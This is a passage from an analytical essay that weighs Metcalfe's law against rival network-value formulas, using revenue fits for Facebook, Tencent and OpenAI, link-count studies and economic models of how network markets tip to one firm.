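Metcalfe complained in 2006 that his critics had offered no evidence. He challenged the three of them to prove their formula with real figures, and said he would keep to his own formula, n², until they did.

The complaint that *N* log *N* lacked data was fair, since the formula rested on a rule of thumb about ranked lists and a disputed reading of how companies behave. But Metcalfe had not tested his square law either, so the lack of data was no reason to prefer it.

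The historical charge against the law also had little evidence behind it. Templeton recalled that investors in the boom mostly valued internet companies in proportion to their visitors, page views or revenue. He asked for an example of a site with 10,000 members that the market valued at four times as much as one with 5,000, and found none in the draft. The law may still have encouraged the spending, since founders cited it, but Templeton's point makes it doubtful that anyone used the square of the membership to set a price.

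Tilly had offered another kind of evidence in *One counter-example, and a possible new POV* (2005), an online discussion thread about the 2005 paper. If Metcalfe's law were true, he wrote, a seller should be able to dominate a market and then raise prices steeply, relying on network effects to keep competitors out. Markets should therefore tend towards very profitable monopolies, and he thought this happened less often than the law would predict. But the law could be true without producing monopolies, for instance because customers use two networks at once or want different things from them. The shortage of monopolies is better evidence against the forecast of a single winner than against the formula.

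The essayist Gwern Branwen takes Metcalfe's side more firmly. Branwen's note *Metcalfe's Law* (2023) calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments "quite poor", theoretically flawed and contradicted by data, but doesn't identify the theoretical flaw. Van Hove had found a flaw in their argument about interconnection, but their objection that some links are worth more than others doesn't depend on that argument. Branwen also observes that companies such as Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese owner of the messaging service WeChat, become much more valuable as they grow. They would also do so under Sarnoff's law or *N* log *N*, so supporting Metcalfe's law over these alternatives requires comparing how well each curve fits the figures. Researchers had begun to publish such comparisons by the time Branwen wrote.

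Even so, Branwen considers the law, though probably true, too dangerous to use as an overriding principle of strategy. Branwen's reasons are that the value of each link may be so small that a network has to become enormous before the effect matters economically, and that there are hints that very large networks become less efficient. This warning is close to the one that Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly had given investors.

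## Testing the laws on revenue and user data

To test any of these laws, a researcher needs one figure for a network's size and another for its value. Size is fairly easy to measure because many companies publish their user numbers. But no company publishes what its network is worth to its users, so most researchers have used revenue instead. Revenue fits a steep curve well, but it is much less clear whether network effects contribute to that curve.

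### The first tests

In an early test, *Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law*, Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues (2013) used data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, rather than company revenue. They had previously identified 13 "capabilities", or ways in which people turn information into economic value. They found that a simple quadratic curve described the relationship between people's access to information and how well each capability turned it into value. To their knowledge, they were the first to validate Metcalfe's law in this way.

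Leo Van Hove, who had already defended the law against the argument from interconnection, thought that this and other tests had serious flaws. In *Testing Metcalfe's law* (Van Hove, 2016), he argued that researchers had to identify which network effects were at work and in which market. If the data cover several markets, researchers usually need to scale each network's size by the size of its market. A network that connects half of Malta has far fewer users than one that connects half of Germany, but it may be about as useful for reaching one's neighbours. They may also have to allow for changes in quality, since a faster internet is worth more even if nobody new joins.

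Van Hove's last objection was to mixing figures for individuals with figures for the whole network. If value *per user* grows with the square of the number of users, for example, total value grows with the cube, whereas Metcalfe's law has total value growing with the square.

After making his corrections, Van Hove re-examined the results of Madureira and colleagues and, unlike them, found that *N*² fitted better than *N* log *N*. This is probably the most relevant evidence in the law's favour, because it concerns what people do with a network rather than what a company earns from it. However, it covers the internet, which no single firm owns.

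Metcalfe published his own test in the engineering magazine *Computer* in December 2013. He used ten years of Facebook data and took the company's annual revenue as the network's value. According to a blog post by Nagurney (2014), he adjusted his curve with a slider in a computer program to "get a pretty good visual fit". A fit by eye doesn't measure the error, so it can't show whether a different curve would have fit better.

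Metcalfe also needed a curve for the growth in users. He chose an S-shaped one, which he called the netoid:

netoid(*t*) = *p*/(1 + *e*^(−*v*(*t* − *h*)))

Here *t* is the year, *p* is the peak number of users, *v* sets the speed of adoption and *h* is the year of fastest growth, when the network reaches half its peak.

In 2015, the computer scientists Xing-Zhou Zhang, J. J. Liu and Zhi-Wei Xu compared the laws more systematically by fitting four of them to the revenue and user numbers of Facebook and Tencent. Metcalfe's law fitted best. Van Hove then repeated the comparison, adding the company's cost per user as a measure of quality and removing Tencent's revenue and costs unrelated to its social networks. Metcalfe's law beat the others even more clearly.

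The netoid also fitted well in 2015, but it put Facebook's eventual peak at 1.45 billion monthly active users, and by 2020 Facebook had 2.80 billion. In *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (2023), Zhang and Xu refitted the curves for both companies, and again they matched past data closely. The new curves raised Facebook's peak to 3.03 billion and lowered Tencent's from 2.61 billion to 2.18 billion.

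### A cube law for Facebook and Tencent

The main purpose of the 2023 paper was to repeat the comparison of laws with 17 years of figures for each company. The researchers adjusted only the height of each curve, to bring it as close as possible to actual revenue. The errors below are the typical gap between curve and revenue, as a percentage of the difference between the company's highest and lowest annual revenue.

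| Law | Total value grows with | Error for Facebook, 2004–2020 | Error for Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff's | *N* | 14.84% | 16.85% |
| Odlyzko and Tilly's | *N* log *N* | 14.32% | 16.43% |
| Metcalfe's | *N*² | 5.65% | 10.91% |
| Cube | *N*³ | 2.55% | 8.48% |
| Fourth power | *N*⁴ | 6.79% | 7.73% |

For Facebook, the cubic law typically missed revenue by about $2.2 billion and the square law by about $4.9 billion. *N* log *N* fit hardly better than a straight line. Branwen's *Metcalfe's Law* relies on fits like these when it says the data contradict Odlyzko and Tilly. That conclusion would be fair if revenue were the same as value to users.

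The table omits Reed's law, which gives absurdly large totals for networks of this size.

Zhang and Xu suggested that groups might explain the cube. They thought the true law for a large social network should lie between Metcalfe's square and Reed's exponential, because users value some of the groups they can form as well as the pairs. They also suggested that Facebook moved to the cube earlier than Tencent because it lets people see their friends' friends, which makes groups easier to start. But they had no data on groups, and many other things could make revenue grow faster than the square of the number of users.

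The best-fitting law also depends on when the data stop. For Facebook, the square has the smallest error in every period ending from 2010 to 2013, and the cube does in every period ending after that. For Tencent, the square fits best in periods ending up to 2016, the cube in those ending in 2017 and 2018, and the fourth power in the one ending in 2019. If revenue unrelated to social networking is excluded, the change to the cube comes in 2018 and the fourth power never fits best. For LinkedIn, the professional network, and Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, *N* log *N* fits better at first and the square fits better later.

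A law that held throughout should predict later revenue from earlier data, but the curve that best fit Facebook in 2013, the square, did not. Even with the correct figure of 2.80 billion users for 2020, it would have predicted revenue of about $39 billion that year, less than half of the actual $86 billion. The cube would have predicted about $98 billion, which is much closer, but its error in 2013 was more than twice as large as the square's, so an analyst at the time would have had no reason to choose it.

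### An exponent from two dates

A short calculation shows where the steepness comes from. Suppose revenue *V* grows as some power of the number of users, so that *V* = *a* × *N*^γ. The exponent γ is 1 for Sarnoff's law, 2 for Metcalfe's and 3 for a cube. With figures for two dates, the constant *a* cancels out and

γ = log(*V*₂/*V*₁)/log(*N*₂/*N*₁)

Between 2013 and 2020, Facebook's users rose from 1.23 to 2.80 billion, or 2.28 times. Its revenue rose from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion, or 10.92 times. The exponent is therefore

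log 10.92/log 2.28 ≈ 2.9

which is nearly a cube, without any curve fitting.

Revenue is the number of users multiplied by revenue per user, which I'll write as *r*. The same formula can therefore take another form:

γ = 1 + log(*r*₂/*r*₁)/log(*N*₂/*N*₁)

Facebook's revenue per user rose from $6.40 to $30.70, almost fivefold. If it had stayed at $6.40, the exponent would have been exactly 1. The part of the exponent above 1 comes from the rise in revenue per user. A network effect is one possible cause of that rise. Others include better advertising software, more advertisements on each page, and businesses moving their budgets from newspapers to the internet.

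The second form also shows why the exponent tends to rise as a company ages. User growth slows because fewer people are left to sign up, which makes the denominator smaller, so the same increase in revenue per user produces a larger exponent. If revenue per user doubles, γ is 2 when the number of users also doubles, but 8.3 when it rises by only 10 percent. This could explain why all four companies moved towards steeper curves, even if people didn't change how they used the networks.

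Tencent is an extreme case. Its revenue rose from $45.46 billion in 2018 to $54.08 billion in 2019, while its users fell from 1.91 to 1.89 billion. The exponent for that year is about −16. If this were a law of network value, Tencent could multiply its revenue by losing users. Zhang and Xu suggested, more plausibly, that each user had come to create more value, or that the company had changed how much of that value it collected. Under either explanation, the size of the network accounts for little of the change in revenue.

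Zhang and Xu added the monthly users of Tencent's two services, QQ and WeChat, so anyone who used both was counted twice. Their total of 1.89 billion is larger than the population of China, where the vast majority of the users live.

### Why revenue is a poor substitute for value

Facebook earned 97.9 percent of its 2020 revenue from advertising. Its users paid nothing, so its revenue measures what advertisers paid to reach them rather than what the service was worth to users. A company that doubles the number of advertisements on a page may earn more while its users enjoy the service less.

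Scala and Delmastro (2023), in *The explosive value of the networks*, tested a wider range of companies. They estimated γ for nine American services that sell advertising, using data from 2002 to 2021. The exponents ranged from 3.1 for the discussion site Reddit to 9.7 for Facebook. An exponent of 9.7 implies that 10 percent more users bring in two and a half times as much revenue. It is hard to believe that the extra users made the service that much more valuable to everyone else.

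Google's search engine had an exponent of 7.2, although people who search do not contact one another. Since revenue can rise steeply without links between users, Facebook's steep curve isn't proof that such links caused it. A data feedback loop that improves search might explain Google's curve, but Scala and Delmastro gave a different reason. They wrote that the non-linear growth in economic value depends on online services' ability to divide their users by age, income, location and so on, and sell each group separately to advertisers.

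Scala and Delmastro also compared Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, across countries. The exponent γ was 6.0 in the United States, 4.3 in the United Kingdom, 3.5 in Italy and 2.3 for the world as a whole. Differences in income per head statistically accounted for 79 percent of the variation between areas. Facebook presumably connects friends in Italy as well as it does in the United States, so the difference makes more sense if γ mainly measures how well Meta sells advertising. Scala and Delmastro similarly suggested that people in richer countries spend more, so advertisers pay more to reach them.

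The steeper curves had some predictive success. When Scala and Delmastro left out one data point at a time and predicted it from the rest, a curve with a free exponent was more accurate than a square law for most services, often by a wide margin. But when revenue grows smoothly, a missing year is easy to predict from the years on either side. The test is therefore little evidence of whether a curve will hold beyond the data, and no evidence of why revenue grew.

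Scala and Delmastro found that a company's stock-market value tended to settle at around ten times its annual advertising revenue. Market value therefore follows much the same curve as revenue, so using it doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Van Hove, Polasik and Kotkowski argued in *Revenues of network platforms* (2024) that testing the laws on the advertising revenue of Facebook and Tencent does "not make much sense" because such tests lack theoretical justification. Van Hove had earlier refined the Tencent test and concluded that it supported Metcalfe's law. The objection seems right, because there is no obvious reason for an advertiser to pay Facebook according to the number of possible pairs among its users.

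### Costs and the passage of time

Zhang and Xu found that costs also follow a cube, but this mostly follows from their revenue result, because they defined cost as revenue minus net profit. If a company keeps about a third of its revenue as profit every year, its costs are about two thirds of its revenue, and the same type of curve will fit both. Facebook's fitted cost curve is almost exactly two thirds as high as its revenue curve. In the 2015 comparison, when revenue followed a square, costs did too.

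In his slide for 3Com, Metcalfe assumed that each extra user costs the same. But Facebook's cost per user roughly tripled, from $6.86 in 2014 to $20.30 in 2020, and so did Tencent's, from $6.84 in 2014 to $21.31 in 2019. Some of this spending presumably went into better products and advertising systems, which would raise revenue per user in a network of any size.

Zhang and Xu tried to separate the two influences by adding Van Hove's measure of quality, cost per user, to each formula. The errors fell, but for Sarnoff's law, *N* log *N* and the square, some of the fitted coefficients became negative, probably because size and spending rose together so closely that the method couldn't separate their effects. Taken literally, a negative coefficient would mean that more users or higher quality reduced revenue.

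Growth over time causes a similar problem, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates fit a power law perfectly, even if they are unrelated. From 2013 to 2020, Facebook's users grew by an average of 12.5 percent a year and its revenue by 41 percent, which gives an exponent of 2.9. A chain of bakeries whose revenue also grew by 41 percent a year would have given the same exponent. A close fit between two rising series is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other, and 17 annual figures contain few fluctuations that could test whether it does.

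During the pandemic in 2020, Facebook's users increased significantly while demand for advertising and its price fell. The cube's error for Facebook more than doubled, from 1.14 percent for the period ending in 2019 to 2.55 percent once 2020 was included. The cube still fitted best, but a larger error would be expected if revenue depends on the advertising market as well as on the number of users.

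Other studies of revenue have the same difficulties. *Network Effects in Facebook*, a case study of the years 2011 to 2017, reports that value per user rose more than Metcalfe's law predicts and treats this as a sign of strong network effects. Something besides the network could equally have been raising value.

Galani and Anagnoste (2024), in *Measure of Network Effect on Social Media Platforms*, tried to deal with this by looking only at the early life of each service. They took the first 15 quarters of data for Facebook, 19 for YouTube and 27 for LinkedIn, and fitted a straight line to revenue per user against the number of users. They treated the slope as the network effect and attributed later changes to products that improve with data. This is a good way to define the effect, since a network effect should raise revenue without any improvement in the product. But they acknowledged that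 advertisements on social media were often irrelevant at first and became more relevant over time. They also ran the regression only on services where revenue per user and the number of users already moved closely together, which makes a clear slope much more likely.

Researchers have so many choices to make that it isn't surprising their results conflict. *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* (2023) observes that data have "substantiated" several incompatible laws, and concludes that empirical research can't settle which is right. This seems too pessimistic. A useful test would need a case where the number of people a user can reach changes while the product and its price stay the same, as might happen when two messaging services connect. Researchers could ask users before and after the change what they would pay to keep the service. None of the revenue studies uses a similar test.

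### Counting links directly

Another way to test the laws is to count the links people use. If people used a constant fraction of the possible links, the number in use would grow with the square of the number of users.

In *Graphs over Time* (2005), Jure Leskovec, Jon Kleinberg and Christos Faloutsos found that the number of links in several growing networks rose faster than the number of members but more slowly than its square, a pattern they called densification. The exponent was about 1.7 for citations between physics papers and between patents, and about 1.2 for connections between the separate networks that make up the internet. When the number of members doubles, these exponents give about 3.2 and 2.3 times as many links, while Metcalfe's law requires four times as many.

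Citations are an unreliable measure of conversation, because an author can cite a hundred papers without any of their authors replying. Telephone records are closer to what Metcalfe had in mind. Markus Schläpfer and colleagues used them in *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2014) and found that the total number of contacts in Portuguese cities grew roughly as population to the power 1.12. People in a city twice as large had about 9 percent more contacts each. That is far closer to the increase of a few percent that *N* log *N* implies for a large network than to the doubling that Metcalfe's law implies.

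This result favours Odlyzko and Tilly quite strongly, at least for telephone calls. But it comes from comparing cities of different sizes, not from following one network as it grows. Counting contacts also gives a call to a plumber the same weight as a call to a sister. Still, the number of people someone talks to is much more closely tied to what a network is worth to them than Facebook's advertising income is.

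*Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* uses a third measure, the amount of traffic a network carries, on the principle that "traffic is value". Traffic at least reflects what users do. But an hour of video uses far more data than a year of text messages, and few people would value it that much more.

### Bitcoin

Researchers have also applied Metcalfe's law to cryptocurrencies, digital currencies whose users keep a shared record of payments. Zhang and Xu cite a 2017 paper by Ken Alabi, who found that such networks appear to follow the law, and a 2018 paper by Timothy Peterson, who found that it describes Bitcoin's price over the medium and long term.

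A market price is in some ways a better measure than advertising revenue, because the people who hold Bitcoin pay it themselves. The main criticism is that a rising price can itself increase the number of active users by attracting speculators. Price and use would then rise together even if additional users did not make Bitcoin more useful to anyone. The number of users is also uncertain, because researchers usually count active addresses, which are similar to account numbers, and one person can have many.

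### The same calculation for an AI firm

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has announced enough figures for the two-date calculation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave weekly user numbers in November 2023, December 2024 and October 2025. In January 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave annualised revenue for the same three years. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its current rate.

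| | Weekly users of ChatGPT | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 100 million | $2 billion | $20 |
| Late 2024 | 300 million | $6 billion | $20 |
| Late 2025 | 800 million | $20 billion | $25 |

In the first year, users and revenue both tripled, so the exponent was 1. It was about 1.2 in the second year and log 10/log 8, or about 1.1, over the whole period. By the standard of the Facebook studies, OpenAI's growth was close to Sarnoff's law.

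That doesn't prove that ChatGPT has no network effects. Competition may have held prices down while the product became more valuable, in which case users kept the gain. The figures are also rough. The user numbers and revenue come from slightly different months, and the revenue includes payments from businesses that use OpenAI's models through an API and may not use ChatGPT at all.

A steep exponent would prove just as little. Suppose the number of weekly users now grows by only 10 percent, to 880 million, while OpenAI sells more advertising, raises the price of its subscriptions and finds more business customers for its API. If revenue per weekly user rises from $25 to $40 as a result, total revenue reaches $35.2 billion. The exponent is then

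1 + log(40/25)/log(880/800) ≈ 5.9

which is about the same as Meta's in the United States. A researcher who fitted a curve to those figures would find growth far steeper than Metcalfe's law predicts, even if none of the first 800 million users had gained anything from the 80 million who joined them.

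## When growing value gives one firm the whole market

We could measure a network's value perfectly and still not know which firm will get the customers. Tilly nevertheless thought that Metcalfe's law, if true, should let one seller dominate a market and raise its prices. Even if a network's value to its users grows with the square of their number, whether a monopoly follows depends on how users choose between rival networks, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

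### Critical mass in a single network

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, published *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service*. He wanted to know how a new service, such as video calling, could attract its first subscribers. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, credits him with laying the foundation for the academic literature on network effects.

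In Rohlfs's simplest version, people care only about how many others subscribe. If a fraction *f* of the population subscribes, the service is worth *w* × *f* to each person, where *w* differs from person to person and ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Value per user is therefore proportional to the number of users, as in Metcalfe's law. At a price *p*, a person wants the service if *w* × *f* is at least *p*, so the fraction of people who want it is 1 − *p*/*f*. The network stops growing or shrinking when

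*f* = 1 − *p*/*f*, which gives *f* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*p*))/2

At a price of 0.21, the two solutions are 0.3 and 0.7, and the lower one is the critical mass. If 40 percent of people subscribe, 47.5 percent want to, and the network grows until it reaches 70 percent. If only 25 percent subscribe, just 16 percent want to, and the network shrinks to nothing. At any price above 0.25, the service can't keep any subscribers, even though nearly three quarters of the population would pay a price just above that if everyone else had joined.

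Rohlfs doubted that people care about the total number of subscribers, because a few principal contacts account for much of anyone's communication. Schmalensee illustrates this with two pairs of people who each want to talk only to their partner. The service can end up with either pair, both pairs or no subscribers, and a seller can build it up one group at a time. According to Schmalensee, Facebook did much the same by launching university by university, and it went on to overtake MySpace, which had started with a large lead.

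In the four-person example, if one pair uses one network and the other pair uses a rival, nobody gains by switching. Every group of friends or colleagues can therefore settle on a single network while the market still has several firms.

### Two rivals with the same product

Rohlfs's model has only one network, which either reaches critical mass or fails. To model competition, suppose two firms charge the same price and share *N* users, each of whom uses one network at a time. The first firm has a fraction *s* of them. Every month, all the users look at the current shares and choose again, weighing each network's value per user against how much they like its design. Some prefer the first firm's design and others the second's, but on average users favor neither.

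Economists often use the logit formula to turn such preferences into market shares. If the first network is worth *D* dollars a month more to each user than the second, before counting tastes, its next share is

1/(1 + *e*^(−*D*/μ))

μ is a dollar amount that measures how much people's tastes differ. When μ is $2, a network worth $2 more gets 73 percent of the users, and one worth $6 more gets 95 percent. The smaller μ is, the more readily people give up their favourite for the network that is worth more.

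Take Odlyzko and Tilly's formula first. If total value grows as *N* log *N*, value per user is *k* × log(users), where *k* is another dollar amount. The difference between the two networks is

*D* = *k* log(*sN*) − *k* log((1 − *s*)*N*) = *k* log(*s*/(1 − *s*))

The size of the market, *N*, cancels out. Putting *D* into the logit formula gives the next share:

*s*^β/(*s*^β + (1 − *s*)^β), where β = *k*/μ

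Each month, the ratio of the leader's users to the rival's becomes its previous value raised to the power β. A 60/40 split is a ratio of 1.5. After one month, the ratio falls to 1.22 if β is 0.5, which gives the leader a 55 percent share, or rises to 1.84 if β is 1.5, which gives it 65 percent.

| Month | Leader's share if β = 0.5 | Leader's share if β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
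| 2 | 53% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 51% | 89% |
| 6 | 50% | 99% |

Every lead shrinks when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1. When β is exactly 1, a 60/40 split lasts indefinitely. Because *N* has cancelled out, a market of a thousand users behaves the same way as a market of a billion.

Metcalfe's law gives a different answer. Value per user is now *a* × users, where *a* is what one more user is worth to each of the others, and the difference between the networks is

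*D* = *asN* − *a*(1 − *s*)*N* = *aN*(2*s* − 1)

A lead of 20 percentage points is still worth more in a larger market, because its value is proportional to *N*. To see when a small lead grows, suppose the first firm's share is one half plus a small amount *x*. Its network is then worth 2*aNx* more to each user than its rival's. Near an even split, the logit formula implies that each extra dollar of value raises the firm's share by 1/(4μ), so next month its share exceeds one half by *x* × *aN*/(2μ). The lead therefore grows if *aN* is larger than 2μ.

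Suppose every additional million users makes a network worth 10 cents a month more to each user, and μ is $2. The threshold is then 40 million users in total. In a market of 20 million, a firm with 60 percent falls to 55 percent the next month and then to an even split. In a market of 60 million, the same firm rises to 65 percent the next month and eventually settles at 93 percent, while the other 7 percent of users stay with the rival because they like it much better. In a market of 100 million, the leader would hold 99 percent. Users' tastes and the value of each contact are the same in all three cases, so growth alone can tip a market under Metcalfe's law.

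William Brock and Steven Durlauf derived this kind of threshold in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (2001), a general model of people who choose between two options and prefer to do what others do. If the wish to conform is weak compared with private tastes, only one outcome is possible. If it is strong, and neither option is better in itself, either can end up with a stable majority, and an even split is unstable. Their condition for the second case becomes *aN* > 2μ when the wish to conform comes from Metcalfe's law.

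Under Sarnoff's law, value per user is constant, so users follow their tastes and any lead disappears within a month. Under Reed's law, if each possible group is worth a millionth of a dollar and μ is still $2, an even split becomes unstable once the whole market has only 44 users.

### How much a lead is worth

If two networks split a billion users 60/40, value per user is 50 percent higher on the larger network under Metcalfe's law. Under *N* log *N* it is only about 2 percent higher, because the natural log of 600 million is 20.21 and that of 400 million is 19.81.

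*N* log *N* can also produce a single winner, even from a 2 percent advantage, if users see little other difference between the products. If *k* is $1, the larger network is worth $20.21 a month to each user and the smaller one $19.81, a difference of about 40 cents. If μ is $2, β is 0.5, and the market evens out because few people will give up their favourite for 40 cents. If μ is 67 cents, β is 1.5 and the market tips.

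A better product can also bring one firm close to a monopoly when β is below 1. A product that would attract 60 percent of users if network size did not matter settles at a 69 percent share when β is 0.5. When β is 0.9, it settles at 98 percent, because each month's gain in users attracts almost as many again. If the two firms then swapped product quality, the smaller firm would rise to the same 98 percent, so a share that high does not show that the market has tipped.

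When β is 1.5, the outcome depends on history as well as quality. An incumbent with more than 69 percent of users keeps gaining share even against that better product, while one with less loses share.

### Early luck

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) asked how a lead arises when two technologies start out equally attractive. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and keep what they bought. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful in proportion to the number of people who have already chosen it.

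Suppose buyers value their favourite technology at $5 more than the alternative, and each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth 10 cents more. As long as neither technology is more than 50 buyers ahead, everyone picks their favourite, and each purchase moves the lead up or down by one, as if by the toss of a coin. Once the lead passes 50, every later buyer chooses the leader, even those who naturally prefer the other technology. On average, it takes about 2,600 buyers for chance to produce such a lead.

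Arthur could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one, and the winner would not necessarily be the better of the two. It seemed to him that petrol cars in North America gained their decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two models were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. He also cited engineering studies suggesting that steam, given equal development, might have done as well or better. In both the earlier version and the published one, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he warned that buyers' expectations about later buyers can make the lock-in worse.

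Arthur's result depends on the gain per buyer staying at 10 cents however many have already bought, which is Metcalfe's assumption. Under *N* log *N*, people abandon their favourite when the *ratio* of users becomes large enough. If *k* is $5, the leader needs 73 percent of all buyers, which is a lead of 46 among the first 100 and 4,621 among the first 10,000. Chance typically produces leads of only about 10 and 100 at those points. Unless one firm gets far enough ahead very early, the market will probably stay shared. Arthur noted that if the lead needed to change people's minds widens fast enough, they may never switch.

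Mathematicians study the same process with Pólya urns. In the original version, someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back with another of the same colour and repeats this indefinitely. In the market version, the chance that the next customer picks a firm is proportional to *F*(*x*), where *x* is the number of customers the firm already has. With *F*(*x*) = *x*^β, this is the *N* log *N* formula from the two-firm contest.

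Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out what happens in the long run. If β is above 1, one firm gets every customer after some point. If β is below 1, equally attractive firms end up with equal shares wherever they started. At exactly 1, the original urn, the final shares are random. More generally, a complete monopoly is certain if the sum

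1/*F*(1) + 1/*F*(2) + 1/*F*(3) + …

is finite for at least one firm, and otherwise it never happens. Metcalfe's law makes *F*(*x*) equal to *e*^(*ax*/μ), which grows so fast that the sum is finite for any positive *a*. In a market that grew for ever, even the weakest Metcalfe effect would therefore end in monopoly. Real markets stop growing, though. If *a* were a tenth of a cent per million users instead of 10 cents, the threshold in the earlier example would be 4 billion people.

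Quality also matters less when growth is this steep. Gottfried and Grosskinsky found that when *F* grows exponentially and the market is already large, a firm's fixed advantage in attractiveness does not affect which starting shares lead to victory. This is probably the best theoretical support for worrying that an inferior firm could win, but it requires the value of each extra user to stay constant at enormous sizes, which even Metcalfe doubted.

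### Expectations and prices

Buyers may also choose the network they expect to be large. Katz and Shapiro built their model around such expectations and required them to be correct in equilibrium. They also assumed that each additional user adds less value than the one before, and eventually almost nothing. This rules out Metcalfe's law, under which every user adds the same amount, so the monopolies in their model do not depend on it.

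They found that incompatible products can always share the market equally. A monopoly is also possible if *v*(*A*) is at least *A*, where *A* is the most that anyone would pay for the product with no other users, and *v*(*A*) is the value that a network of *A* users adds. (The model measures users and money on the same scale.) If *A* is 10 and *v*(*y*) is 4√*y*, a network of 10 users adds 12.6, so the condition holds. With the same products, costs and tastes, the outcome then depends on what buyers expect. If they expect only one firm to survive, it sells 11.9 units, and a rival that nobody expects to have users could not sell anything even at a price of zero. If they expect two equal firms, each sells 6.8 units.

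Katz and Shapiro also found that a monopolist can sometimes earn less than it would with a competitor. Buyers know that a monopolist will set a high price and attract fewer users, so they value its network less before they join. The firm would earn more if it could promise a large network, but without a competitor the promise isn't credible.

Tilly expected the winner to raise its price, which in the two-firm contest reduces *D*. Under *N* log *N*, with *k* at $1 and μ at 67 cents, a firm with 99 percent of users can charge up to (*k* − μ) × log 99, or about $1.53 a month, more than its rival before its share starts to fall. This premium is modest for a service worth about $20 a month, and it doesn't grow with the market.

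Metcalfe's law supports Tilly much better. With the earlier figures of 10 cents per million users and a μ of $2, the leader in a market of 60 million can charge about 83 cents more than its rival and keep its position. In a market of 600 million, it can charge nearly $50 more. His inference therefore holds for a market far above the threshold if people must choose one network and can't reach the other from it. These figures also assume that users leave one at a time. If a whole office or group of friends moved together, they would take part of the network's value with them.

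### Connecting networks and using both

With full interconnection, users of either network can reach all *N* people. Both networks then offer the same value per user, so *D* is zero and people choose by taste alone. A firm with 99 percent of users would fall to half if the products were otherwise equally good. This is true under all the laws, because in each of them value per user depends only on the number of people a user can reach. Katz and Shapiro reached the same conclusion with a different model, which has only one equilibrium when all products are compatible, with all firms the same size.

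Partial interconnection also makes a market less likely to tip. Suppose a contact on the other network counts as half a contact, perhaps because text messages get through but video calls don't. Under Metcalfe's law, the threshold in the earlier example doubles from 40 million users to 80 million. Under *N* log *N*, β falls to a third of its value, so a β of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and the market no longer tips.

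The largest firm may have good reason to refuse compatibility, as the history of disputes between internet carriers suggests. In the Katz and Shapiro example, a firm's profit is the square of its sales, and the monopolist earns about 142. If it made its product compatible with a rival's, each firm would sell about 9 units and earn about 81. Their combined profit of about 162 would exceed the monopolist's, and the buyers' surplus would more than double. But the former monopolist would earn about 61 less unless the rival compensated it.

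The leading firm can block compatibility that depends on an industry standard, because a standard needs everyone's agreement, but a rival can build an adapter without it. Katz and Shapiro cite a program from the 1960s that let Honeywell computers run software written for IBM's. In their survey of research on network effects and switching costs, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour public policies that encourage compatible products.

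Multi-homing works without the leader's consent. If a fraction *h* of people use both networks, everyone can reach them from either one, and only the remaining users make the larger network more attractive. Under *N* log *N* this multiplies β by

(1 − *h*)/(1 + *h*)

If a fifth of people use both, the factor is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. This lowers a β of 1.5 to exactly 1, and the market no longer tips to one firm. Under Metcalfe's law, the same overlap raises the tipping threshold from 40 million users to 50 million, so multi-homing delays tipping in a growing market but may not prevent it.

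Sun and Tse (2007), in *When Does the Winner Take All in Two-Sided Markets?*, found a similar pattern in a model where two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, attract each other. One network dominates when users tend to join only one. The more they tend to join several, the more likely two networks are to survive.

### Conditions for a single platform

Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne turned this research into advice for managers in 2006. A two-sided market, in their terms, brings together two groups of users on a platform, as a credit card does with shoppers and shops. The network effects are indirect, because shoppers want a card that many shops accept and shops want one that many shoppers carry. According to Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, in *Strategies for Two-Sided Markets*, a single platform is likely to serve the whole market under three conditions:

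- Using several platforms is expensive for at least one of the groups.
- Network effects are positive and strong, at least for the users who find it expensive to use several platforms.
- Neither group has a strong preference for special features.

In the two-firm contest, these conditions correspond to a small *h*, a large *k* or *a*, and a small μ. DVDs met all of them. Few households would buy several incompatible players, studios didn't want to produce every film in several formats, and a player connected to a standard television couldn't offer a much better picture than its competitors. The market tipped to one format, but that doesn't always give one firm all the customers. The manufacturers had pooled their technology in 1995 to avoid a fight, so Sony, Toshiba, Samsung and others all sold DVD players.

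Eisenmann and colleagues report that American Express had issued only 5 percent as many cards as Visa but earned high margins because business travellers valued a card with no preset spending limit. In terms of the model, a minority with a very strong preference can support a small network that the average user would reject.

Sellers may have reasons to avoid the largest platform. Many makers of car parts refused to join Covisint, an online exchange organised by car manufacturers, because they feared pressure on their prices. Karle, Peitz and Reisinger observe that two or more platforms keep substantial market shares in several industries. Earlier research attributed this to differences between the platforms. In their own model, competition among sellers also affects how many platforms survive. The value laws leave out this effect because under them every additional seller benefits everyone.

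A platform can also win its market and then lose it to a firm from a neighbouring one. RealNetworks dominated software for streaming audio and video in the late 1990s. Microsoft then included a free streaming server in its server operating system, which companies that published music and video needed anyway. By 2003, 42 percent of North American internet users named Microsoft's player as their main one, against 19 percent for Real's. Real presumably had the same network effects as before, but they didn't protect it from a firm that already had a relationship with Real's customers.

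The first firm to enter a market doesn't always win it. Google entered web search several years after the pioneers, and Eisenmann and colleagues attribute part of its success to a simpler home page and an improved version of another firm's advertising system.

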